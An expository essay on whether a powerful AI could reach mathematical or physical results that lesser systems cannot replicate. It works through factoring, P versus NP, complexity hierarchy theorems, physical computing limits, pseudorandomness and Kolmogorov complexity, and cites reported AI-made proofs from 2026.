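# Whether advanced AI could reach an understanding of mathematics or physics that no lesser system can replicate

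## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A recurring claim is that a powerful enough artificial intelligence (AI) system could, by computation alone, find patterns in mathematics or nature that people and weaker machines could neither find nor follow. The most ambitious version is that such a system could understand mathematics or physics completely. The claim leads some people to hope that science can be completed and others to fear machines that nobody can supervise.

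The claim contains several assertions that must be judged separately. One is already true of a pocket calculator, and another may have no clear meaning. Here, a lesser system is a person, group or machine with less time, memory or processing power than the system it is compared with. Replicating a result means reaching it by one's own computation, within stated limits on time and memory.

### Multiplying and factoring

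Most people can multiply 83 by 97 on paper and get 8,051. Factoring 8,051 back into 83 and 97 takes longer. The obvious method is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn (a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself) until one divides it evenly. That happens at the twenty-third prime, 83.

With longer numbers the difference becomes enormous. Below are two primes of 135 digits each, followed by their product, which has 270.

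```
p = 636606729769440499166579950236036751749912014371509557713570027
    508971809534551913252252094954941974952859310861988904737359709
    200557919

q = 647218161102195448058768698177623951380616936266986989243011933
    572862870905830904361851542450154852431416136790787107595965374
    752513489

p × q =
    4120234369866595438555313653325759481798116998443279828454556264
    3387644556524842619809887042316184187926142024718886949256093177
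    6375033421130982397485150944909106910269861031862704114880866970
    5649029036536588674337317208131041051908642547932826013912576240
    33946373269391
```

The product is RSA-896, a challenge number named after the RSA encryption scheme and its length of 896 binary digits, or bits. In RSA, anyone may know the product, but reading the encrypted messages requires its two prime factors. Weis found these factors on 19 September 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published them in *RSA-896* (2026).

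Anyone with a calculator can check the last six digits of the product. Multiplying the last six digits of the two primes gives 557,919 × 513,489 = 286,485,269,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 269391. The full multiplication, done as schools teach it, takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit products and many additions. A person with a pencil would need a long day to do this, while a phone needs a tiny fraction of a second.

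Trial division in the other direction would have to get through more than 10¹³² primes before reaching p, which no computer could do in the lifetime of the universe. People instead use better algorithms, which exploit regularities in arithmetic but still need a lot of computation. Factoring RSA-250, a 250-digit number, took roughly 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core for 2,700 years, spread over tens of thousands of machines (Schneier 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time (Eisele 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The two totals can't be compared directly, because a graphics processor does far more arithmetic than a core in the same time. Claude's part in factoring RSA-896 was to adapt existing factoring software to the new hardware.

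The keys that protect real traffic are longer, usually 2,048 bits or more. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 10¹⁰ times as much effort as factoring an 862-bit challenge number, assuming no one finds a better algorithm. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also judged that non-quantum computers could not break a 2,048-bit key.

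### Finding, checking and understanding

Finding means producing an answer, checking means confirming that it is right, and understanding means grasping why it is right well enough to explain it and use it elsewhere. A person or machine can do some of these without the others more often than one might expect.

In early September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number and stated that it divided RSA-260, the 862-bit challenge number. He said nothing about his method beyond a remark about paper and pencil. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* speculated about his method and reported that he had seemingly used no AI. kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reported that graphics processors and AI agents had helped. Anyone could accept the result without knowing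 how he found it, because a single division confirms it.

A proof leaves much more to understand than a pair of primes does. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-made proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently by adding and multiplying. Both proofs came with a version in Lean, a proof assistant in which proofs are written as code so that a small trusted program can check every step. A day later, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) judged that Lean certified the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand, but admitted that he understood little of them so far.

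Another AI-made result is labeled with the same distinction. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a new method for a famous logic problem, and it too has a Lean version. Its repository marks it "Human understanding: some parts". People may later understand more of it. OpenAI published its own proof of a closely related result in the same week, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) notes that Shiva Kintali posted a simplified account of that proof within a day or so.

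### Four versions of the claim

1. A stronger system gets there sooner. Lesser systems could reach the same results, but later or with more effort.
2. A stronger system finds what no lesser system could find within any realistic budget, though others can check the result.
3. Lesser systems could neither find, check nor understand what the stronger system finds.
4. The stronger system comprehends mathematics or physics absolutely, so that nothing true in the field lies beyond its knowledge and understanding.

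The factoring of RSA-896 is an instance of version 1. Suppose an AI system published the factors of a 2,048-bit key tomorrow. Everyone could check them, but whether the feat supported version 2 would depend on how the system did it. If it had simply used more computing power than anyone else could gather, version 2 would fit. If it had discovered a fast algorithm, lesser systems would have lacked an idea rather than power, and any that learned the algorithm could repeat the feat on a small computer. Anyone who asserts version 2 should say whether they mean a shortage of computing power or of ideas.

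Version 3 requires much more than version 2, which still covers results that people can check but never manage to understand. Version 4 differs in kind because it does not compare two systems. A machine could get so far ahead of human mathematicians that none could ever follow it, and still know only a small fraction of what is true.

### What computation costs

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or machine can follow without judgement. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any algorithm when given the instructions as input. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, so a laptop with enough time and storage could run any program that a data centre can run. Versions 2 and 3 therefore have to mention a budget, because without a limit on resources, a lesser computer could replicate anything that a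 more powerful one did by computing.

The important question is therefore how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, usually written n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps rises as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if adding 1 to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes a billion steps a second.

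| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | 27,000 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

If an algorithm's running time grows as n³, a machine a thousand times faster can solve problems ten times as large in the same time. If the running time grows as 2ⁿ, the faster machine can only increase the problem size by ten, for example from 60 to 70. More computing power therefore helps very little against exponential growth, and solving much larger problems requires a better algorithm.

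Computer scientists call a problem feasible if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. P is the class of feasible yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. "Does this number have a factor below one million, other than 1?" is in NP, because the factor itself is the evidence. The question of whether a traveller can visit every city on a list and return home within a given distance is also in NP. Five cities allow 12 different round trips, ten allow 181,440 and sixty allow about 10⁸⁰, but adding up the length of one proposed trip stays easy.

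Everything in P is also in NP. The unsolved P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal, that is, whether everything easy to check is also easy to find. Most experts believe that the classes differ, and Aaronson put his confidence at 96% in November 2026. The route problem is one of thousands that are NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP (*Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions*, Scientific American).

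Another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, shows how beliefs about hardness can change. Its input is a set of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each condition naming at most three of them ("A, or not B, or C"), and the question is whether some assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. A 1985 algorithm that Cook describes replaces the 2 with about 1.618. For 100 variables, this cuts the table's 40 trillion years to roughly 25,000, ignoring a factor for the formula's length. Many researchers then relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that no algorithm for 3-SAT can avoid exponential growth in running time. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it with AI-made proofs. The new algorithms beat every exponential rate once n is large enough, but they are not known to run in polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open.

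Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm behind its main theorem is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size, so the result refuted a widely used assumption without making any practical calculation faster.

A hardness assumption is an unproved but widely relied-on belief that a problem is out of reach. RSA relies on one about factoring, which is now in some doubt. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at the two companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare,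 who had been briefed and told people to assume that the weaknesses affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common scheme. However, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation, as of 25 November, that either company had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, also rejected the word "cracked", to the best of his understanding. Factoring is hard by every public method, but an unpublished method could be faster.

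Intractable problems can be solved in principle, but only in more steps than any available computer can carry out. For undecidable problems, no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs. The standard example is deciding, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A larger computer may settle more cases, but no computer can settle them all.

Such statements concern the worst case. Half of all 270-digit numbers are even and so obviously have 2 as a factor, and RSA is secure only because its users choose numbers that are hard to factor. People who plan routes or design chips face NP-complete problems daily and manage, partly because their cases are often easier than the worst and partly because a nearly optimal answer is good enough. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay arguing that a superintelligence could not answer every question, concedes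 that the theorems leave open whether any particular process has a shortcut.

### Laplace, Gödel and Good

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and was vast enough to analyse it all. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes his conclusion that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intellect, which would see the past and future alike. People who make the modern claim often assume only the unlimited power of analysis, and expect complete knowledge of the laws and data to follow from it. For example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that arrives at general relativity as a hypothesis from three video frames of a falling apple.

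Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic settles every arithmetical question. In March 1956 he wrote to John von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could find a proof of length n. If about n or n² steps were enough, he wrote, the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions "could be completely replaced by a machine". *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, retells this passage as the origin of P versus NP. A fast method of finding proofs would be an algorithm, so lesser computers could run it too. If P equals NP, and the algorithm that shows it is practical, everybody could find proofs quickly and version 2 would lose most of its force.

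In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. His definition concerns only performance, so it leaves open whether people could check or understand what the machine produced, and whether the improvements would ever reach a limit.

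### Which evidence bears on which version

Version 1 can be tested with just a record of who solved what, when and with what resources. Hardly anyone disputes this version, and the proofs of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the distribution of primes, are far more impressive examples of it than factoring.

No record of that kind can establish version 2. A problem may have stayed open for half a century because people lacked one idea, or because few of them worked on it. Showing that no lesser system could have found the answer requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every possible method needs more than a certain number of steps. Because few lower bounds have been proved, much of the case for version 2 rests on hardness assumptions, and what happened to the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives some reason to be cautious about them.

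Under version 3, lesser systems cannot check a finding, so they cannot confirm that it is correct. People could therefore never have a verified example in which they were the lesser system. Support has to come from theorems about what a weak checker can verify, or from proxies, such as experiments that measure how much people learn from the inner workings of a trained model. A result that lesser systems can check is not an example of version 3, but it does not refute version 3 in general.

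The evidence on version 4 comes mainly from logic, physics and philosophical argument about what complete comprehension would be. Mathematics and physics need separate treatment because a reasoner can do mathematics from axioms without measurements, while some questions in physics depend on data that nobody has collected or that no longer exist. *The Structure of Opacity* separates these questions from those that only lack the right abstraction. A more powerful intellect has a large advantage on questions of the second kind. It can also infer more than people do from surviving traces, but it cannot recover information that the world no longer contains.

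## What theory says a larger computer can do that a smaller one cannot

### The same program, run more slowly

A small computer, or a person with a pencil, can run a large computer's program by keeping a record of everything in the large computer's memory and updating it one instruction at a time. Each instruction takes the small computer several steps, mostly to look things up, but the answer is the same.

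Suppose a computer carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, and reaches an answer in one second. A person doing one step a second without ever sleeping would need 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 32 billion years, which is more than twice the present age of the universe. Each step is simple enough for a child, so only the time required prevents the person from replicating the result.

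Memory is a second limit. A program that takes 10¹⁸ steps may write to as many as 10¹⁸ places, and a person following it by hand would need a notebook entry for each. A machine can save memory by erasing intermediate results and working them out again later, but this takes much more time. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, proved in 2025 that t steps of computation need only about √t entries, multiplied by a slowly growing factor. A program of 10¹⁸ steps would therefore need billions of entries instead of a billion billion.

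The lesser system also needs to have the program. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) adapts an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Even with the program, running it would not bring understanding. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to study human civilisation. The ant might succeed, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

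### A larger budget provably solves more problems

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that clever programming cannot always make up for a shortage of time. By their time hierarchy theorem, a sufficiently larger allowance of steps always lets a computer solve additional yes-or-no problems. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps on an input of length n, but no program solves them in n² steps or in any fixed multiple of n².

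The proof constructs such a problem by a method called diagonalisation. A program is text, so it can take its own text as input.

1. Let D be a program that reads a text of n characters, runs that text as a program on itself, and stops after n³ steps. If the run has produced an answer by then, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers "no".
2. Suppose that a faster program, M, always gives the same answers as D but needs only about n² steps.
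3. Give D the text of M, padded with blank comments to make n large. M needs about n² steps on this text. D has to follow M instruction by instruction, which is slower, but for large n it still finishes within n³ steps.
4. D now gives the opposite of M's answer, so M does not always agree with D after all.

The argument works however well M is designed. Without the limit on steps, nearly the same argument shows that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that runs a supposedly infallible predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

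Nobody needs an answer to D's question, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a problem people care about needs the larger budget, but some recognisable problems do. In the early 1980s researchers showed that deciding whether the player to move can force a win in chess or Go on an n by n board is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time (for Go, under the Japanese rules). It follows from the hierarchy theorem that no polynomial-time method exists. Computers have not solved either game on ordinary boards, but they choose moves well enough to beat every human player.

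The hierarchy theorem also does not put any single answer out of reach. For any one yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, and both are tiny. Only an infinite set of questions can be beyond every program with the smaller budget. A conjecture is one question, so the theorem cannot show that its solution is beyond lesser systems, which version 2 of the claim would require.

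### What extra speed buys

The hierarchy theorem compares resource limits that grow at different rates. Two real machines usually differ by a fixed factor, and how much that factor helps depends on the problem. For example, suppose one computer can just handle inputs of size 100 in a day, and another is 10¹² times as fast.

| Growth in the number of steps | Size the faster machine can handle in a day |
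|---|---|
| n² | 100,000,000 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 |
| 2 to the power √n | about 2,490 |
| 1.618ⁿ | about 157 |
| 2ⁿ | about 140 |

With n², the faster machine can handle inputs a million times as large, because a million squared is 10¹². With 2ⁿ, it can handle only 40 more bits, because 10¹² is about 2⁴⁰. The 1985 algorithm for 3-SAT that Cook describes has the rate 1.618ⁿ. The third row shows growth slower than any exponential. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis brought this kind of improvement for 3-SAT, although the new algorithms have a different rate.

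If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n, the slower machine can solve inputs up to size 100 in a day, and the faster one up to size 140. If it takes n² steps, the slower machine's limit is still 100, but the faster one can reach 100 million, a size that would take the slower one 2.7 billion years. Speed therefore gives a stronger system its widest lead on problems that theorists call feasible, such as large simulations and searches through huge collections of data, and hardly any lead on those they call intractable.

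### The computing budget of the universe

Physics limits how much computing any machine can do. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. One kilogram of matter, with all its energy devoted to computing, could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same limit to all the energy in the observable universe over its whole history and got a maximum of about 10¹²⁰ operations.

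An encryption key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values. Setting 2ᵏ equal to 10¹²⁰ gives k = 120 ÷ 0.30103, or about 398.6. If testing a key took only one operation, a computer made of the entire observable universe could by now have tried every 398-bit key, but not every 399-bit key. The one-kilogram computer could try every 193-bit key in a year.

Quantum computers extend the limit on blind search but do not remove it. The best quantum method needs about the square root of the number of possibilities in steps, which doubles the longest searchable key to about 797 bits. In November 2026, an AI-made proof ruled out another class of quantum shortcuts. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that these shortcuts would have found a yes-or-no property of exponentially many random bits with a more than polynomial advantage over ordinary computers. The result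 does not apply to quantum factoring because factoring exploits a special structure in its input.

Lloyd's figure can rule out a method of solving a problem without ruling out a solution. Factoring RSA-896 by trial division would take more than 10¹³² divisions, a trillion times Lloyd's limit for the entire universe, yet a better algorithm factored it in ten days. Showing that a problem is physically out of reach therefore also requires a lower bound on the number of operations any method would need.

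### Limits proved in 2026

Theorists had few strong lower bounds for natural problems until AI systems supplied several in November 2026. VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities that look almost alike and are calculated from a matrix, or table of numbers. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of a matrix whose three rows hold the numbers 1 to 9 in order, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. For a smaller matrix with the rows 1 2 and 3 4, the determinant subtracts one product from the other, 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, while the permanent adds them, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

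```
determinant = 1·4 − 2·3 = −2
permanent   = 1·4 + 2·3 = 10
```

If the rows of a matrix are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. Written out in full, the permanent and the determinant of an n-by-n matrix are each a sum of n! products, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products for a 20-by-20 matrix. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts, and a standard method needs only a few thousand operations for a matrix of that size. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations.

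Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that computing the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The two AI-made proofs confirmed this for every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant. According to Aaronson, both proofs seem to compress the computation and then finish with diagonalisation, the method behind the hierarchy theorem.

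He also reports that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as e^(c·(log n)^(4/3)), where n is the number of rows in the matrix and c is some constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power nᵏ equals e^(k·log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, though possibly only for very large n. If c were 1, Anthropic's bound would exceed n³ only for matrices with more than 500 billion rows. The true number of operations could lie anywhere between Anthropic's bound and 2ⁿ.

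Computers can also manipulate the individual bits of a number, and the theorem does not cover methods that do this. Gil notes that such operations help with many problems, though it is not clear how they would help with the permanent.

OpenAI claims to have proved exactly how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices must grow with n (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). The school method takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen multiplied 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight (Faisal, 2026). Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and decades of further work brought it to just above 2.37.

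In October 2026, OpenAI proved that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^(9/4) operations, an exponent of 2.25. Rafael Pass then gave an independent proof, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method. On 24 November, OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so no method can have a smaller exponent. Many researchers had hoped for an exponent of 2, which would have made multiplying matrices almost as fast as writing down their entries (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10¹² operations, a method with exponent 2.37 takes about 3 × 10⁹, and one with exponent 9/4 takes 10⁹, while an exponent of 2 would have required only 10⁸.

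No intelligence can beat 9/4 by doing arithmetic on the entries, although a better design could still reduce the work by a constant factor. On the same day, OpenAI released a similar result for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that transforming N samples takes essentially N·√(log N) steps, compared with N·log N for the method in use since the 1960s. For a million samples, that is four to five times fewer steps, again ignoring constants, and nobody will ever do much better. On these two tasks, a superintelligence could not find an algorithm with a better growth rate, and any lesser system can use the published ones.

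### P versus NP is still open

As of early December 2026, nobody had published a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP. On 28 November, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but still treated the problem as unsolved. According to the article's summary, a solution would put bank transactions and nuclear secrets at risk. A practical algorithm showing that P = NP could do that, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not.

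The difficulty is partly understood, because theorists have proved that whole families of arguments must fail. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) lists three such barriers:

- Relativisation (1975) blocks arguments that only run programs and reverse their answers, as D does. These arguments would work unchanged if every program could consult a helper that answered certain questions instantly. With some helpers P equals NP and with others it does not, so no such argument can decide the matter.
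- Natural proofs (1994) covers most known ways of proving lower bounds for circuits. If one of them established P ≠ NP, it would also yield a way to tell pseudorandom numbers, which a short rule generates, from truly random ones. Cryptographers assume that no feasible test can do this.
- Algebrisation (2008) extends the first barrier to arguments that add certain algebraic techniques.

Aaronson expects that diagonalisation let the VP ≠ VNP proofs get round the second barrier, so that barrier may be weaker than it once looked. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) cites two experts who disagree about how much this helps. Tom Gur of Cambridge considers the advance far beyond earlier techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP will still need new mathematics.

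Forecasts of a proof that P ≠ NP have changed quickly. 新智元 reports that in June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow saw no workable line of attack. He advised would-be solvers to try first to prove that satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT have no n² algorithm, and said they would fail at that too. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, written before VP ≠ VNP was proved, predicts no proof by people or machines within its author's lifetime. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he felt, for the first time, that a proof was not far off. AI agents had begun a public attempt three days earlier, with Lean checking every claim. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, counted 457 verified intermediate results after about twenty hours and found no sign in them that an answer was closer.

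William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled his colleagues three times on whether P ≠ NP. The share who believed it was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among those who had thought hard about the problem. The results of 2026 give some reason to discount these earlier polls. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the matrix multiplication exponent was 2. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

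### Whether complexity caps a superintelligence

Some writers conclude from such limits that AI cannot get far ahead of people. In a careful version of this argument, Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years of 2016, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He points out that even exponential improvement in computers is too slow for problems whose difficulty grows faster, and that no improvement makes an undecidable problem decidable. He concedes that these limits often concern worst cases and that AI mostly relies on heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. But he argues that heuristics have limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems, including approximately.

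Gwern disputes a stronger form of the argument, mainly the writer Ramez Naam's version. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, in which case an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the AI could copy itself and get a successor just as intelligent. Returns may well diminish, but an AI can also obtain more computers, and its improvement may not stop until it is far above the human level.

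Worst cases seldom matter in practice. Gwern notes that people have found the exact shortest round trip through 85,900 points, and that by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly to follow. Constant factors, which complexity theory ignores, can make one system thousands of times faster than another. They can also cancel a theoretical gain, as Szeider found with OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT.

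Small advantages also compound. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with a leading program's 2016 rating of 3358. With that gap, the program should score about 94% of the points in single games. If one treats that as its chance of winning each game, it would win a best-of-five match 99.8% of the time.

An AI-made proof from 2026 strengthens Walsh's point about heuristics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, beyond a certain level of accuracy. One of them is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known fast algorithm always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If P ≠ NP, no feasible method can guarantee a higher share on every network, whether a human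 or an AI designs it. This too is a worst-case limit, and a method can do much better on real networks.

Walsh is right that there are things no superintelligence could do, and Gwern agrees that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. But a limit that applies equally to everyone does not determine how much two systems below it can differ in ability, and on that question Gwern has the stronger argument.

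His reply gives less support to the idea of discoveries that nobody else could make. Lesser systems can also approximate, change the problem and concentrate on the easier cases. The way small advantages compound is more relevant, because a long proof fails if one essential step is wrong. A system that errs on 1% of steps gets through a thousand-step argument without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that errs on 0.1% succeeds more than a third of the time. But if the weaker system can recognise its bad steps as it makes them, it can redo each one instead of starting again, and then it needs only modestly more work than the stronger system.

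## Patterns that exist but cannot feasibly be found

### A megabyte from a 256-bit seed

Suppose a laptop encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a modern cipher, using a secret key of 256 random bits. If each encrypted number is 256 bits long, the first 31,250 fill a megabyte, or 8 million bits. The cipher's program is only a few thousand characters long. Together, the program and the key fully describe the megabyte, and the laptop can run the program in a fraction of a second.

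Someone who receives only the megabyte sees what look like 8 million coin tosses. Compression software cannot shorten the file, and nobody has published a feasible test that can distinguish such files from real coin tosses. Yet the file has a very strong pattern, because this program can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2^8,000,000 possible megabytes. Anyone who learns the seed can confirm the pattern by running the program. Without the seed, a supercomputer checking 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

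Strings like this are pseudorandom. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from truly random bits. More exactly, for any such test and every fixed power c, the probabilities of accepting a generated string and a random string differ by less than 1/kᶜ once k is large enough. So no feasible method can predict the next bit appreciably better than guessing.

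Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP might be true without them, because NP problems might be hard only in rare cases.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible seeds, so a supercomputer a billion times as fast as a laptop can search seeds only about 30 bits longer in the same time. The only additional patterns it can find by brute force are those whose seeds fall within that narrow range of lengths.

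### Short programs, slow programs and hidden programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. The choice of programming language changes it by at most a fixed amount. A string of a million repetitions of "01" has a very low complexity. A long sequence of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its length, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is less than one in a million.

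No algorithm can compute K for every string. The time-bounded version, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. A computer can work out Kᵗ by running every program shorter than x for t steps, but this takes exponentially long. The megabyte has a low K, and it also has a low Kᵗ because its program is fast.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object's logical depth is roughly the time its shortest programs take to produce it. In the exact definition, an object x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces x in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits. Bennett regards those s bits as ad hoc assumptions in a hypothesis about where x came from.

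A record of coin tosses is shallow, since a program can just list the results. A table of the best move in every chess position with up to seven pieces is deep, as far as anyone knows. A short program can derive the table from the rules of chess, but only after months on a large computer.

| String | Shortest description | Time to run it | Finding it from the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| "01" a million times | tiny | short | easy |
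| A megabyte of coin tosses | about a megabyte | short | nothing shorter to find |
| The chess table | short | months | easy for anyone who recognises chess |
| The megabyte from the seed | short | short | infeasible, if the cipher is secure |

Bennett calls an object cryptic if a near-shortest program for it is hard to compute from the object. The megabyte is cryptic but shallow, while the chess table is deep but not cryptic.

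Depth is an obstacle to replication. Under Bennett's slow-growth law, no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A lesser system that knows the rules of chess therefore cannot produce the table quickly, but it can copy the table and look up moves at once. Bennett calls a deep object "wise" if it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects quick to compute. A stronger system that published such objects would pass on much of the benefit of its computing time.

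### Secure encryption requires hidden patterns

A feasible program that computed Kᵗ for any string would reveal that the megabyte has a pattern, because it would report a few thousand characters instead of 8 million bits. Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average. This holds for any polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, where ε is a positive constant. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every feasible algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large enough.

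To show that hard complexity gives a one-way function, Liu and Pass construct the function.

1. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program produced.
2. Suppose someone could usually invert this function. Given a string z, they could ask for an input that leads to the output (ℓ, z), for each ℓ in turn.
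3. The smallest ℓ for which this works is the length of the shortest fast program for z, which is Kᵗ(z).
4. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function must be at least somewhat hard to invert. A standard construction then turns it into a fully one-way function.

In the other direction, a one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, and an algorithm for Kᵗ would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings by their short descriptions. But if the algorithm sometimes errs, its errors could fall on exactly those outputs, because they are such a small fraction of all strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness, which makes its outputs too common for the errors to cover them all.

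Approximate answers do not avoid the problem. Guessing that every n-bit string has complexity n is nearly right almost every time, since almost all strings are patternless. Liu and Pass show that any feasible algorithm that does slightly better than this guess could break every one-way function. The difficulty is concentrated in the small share of strings that have patterns.

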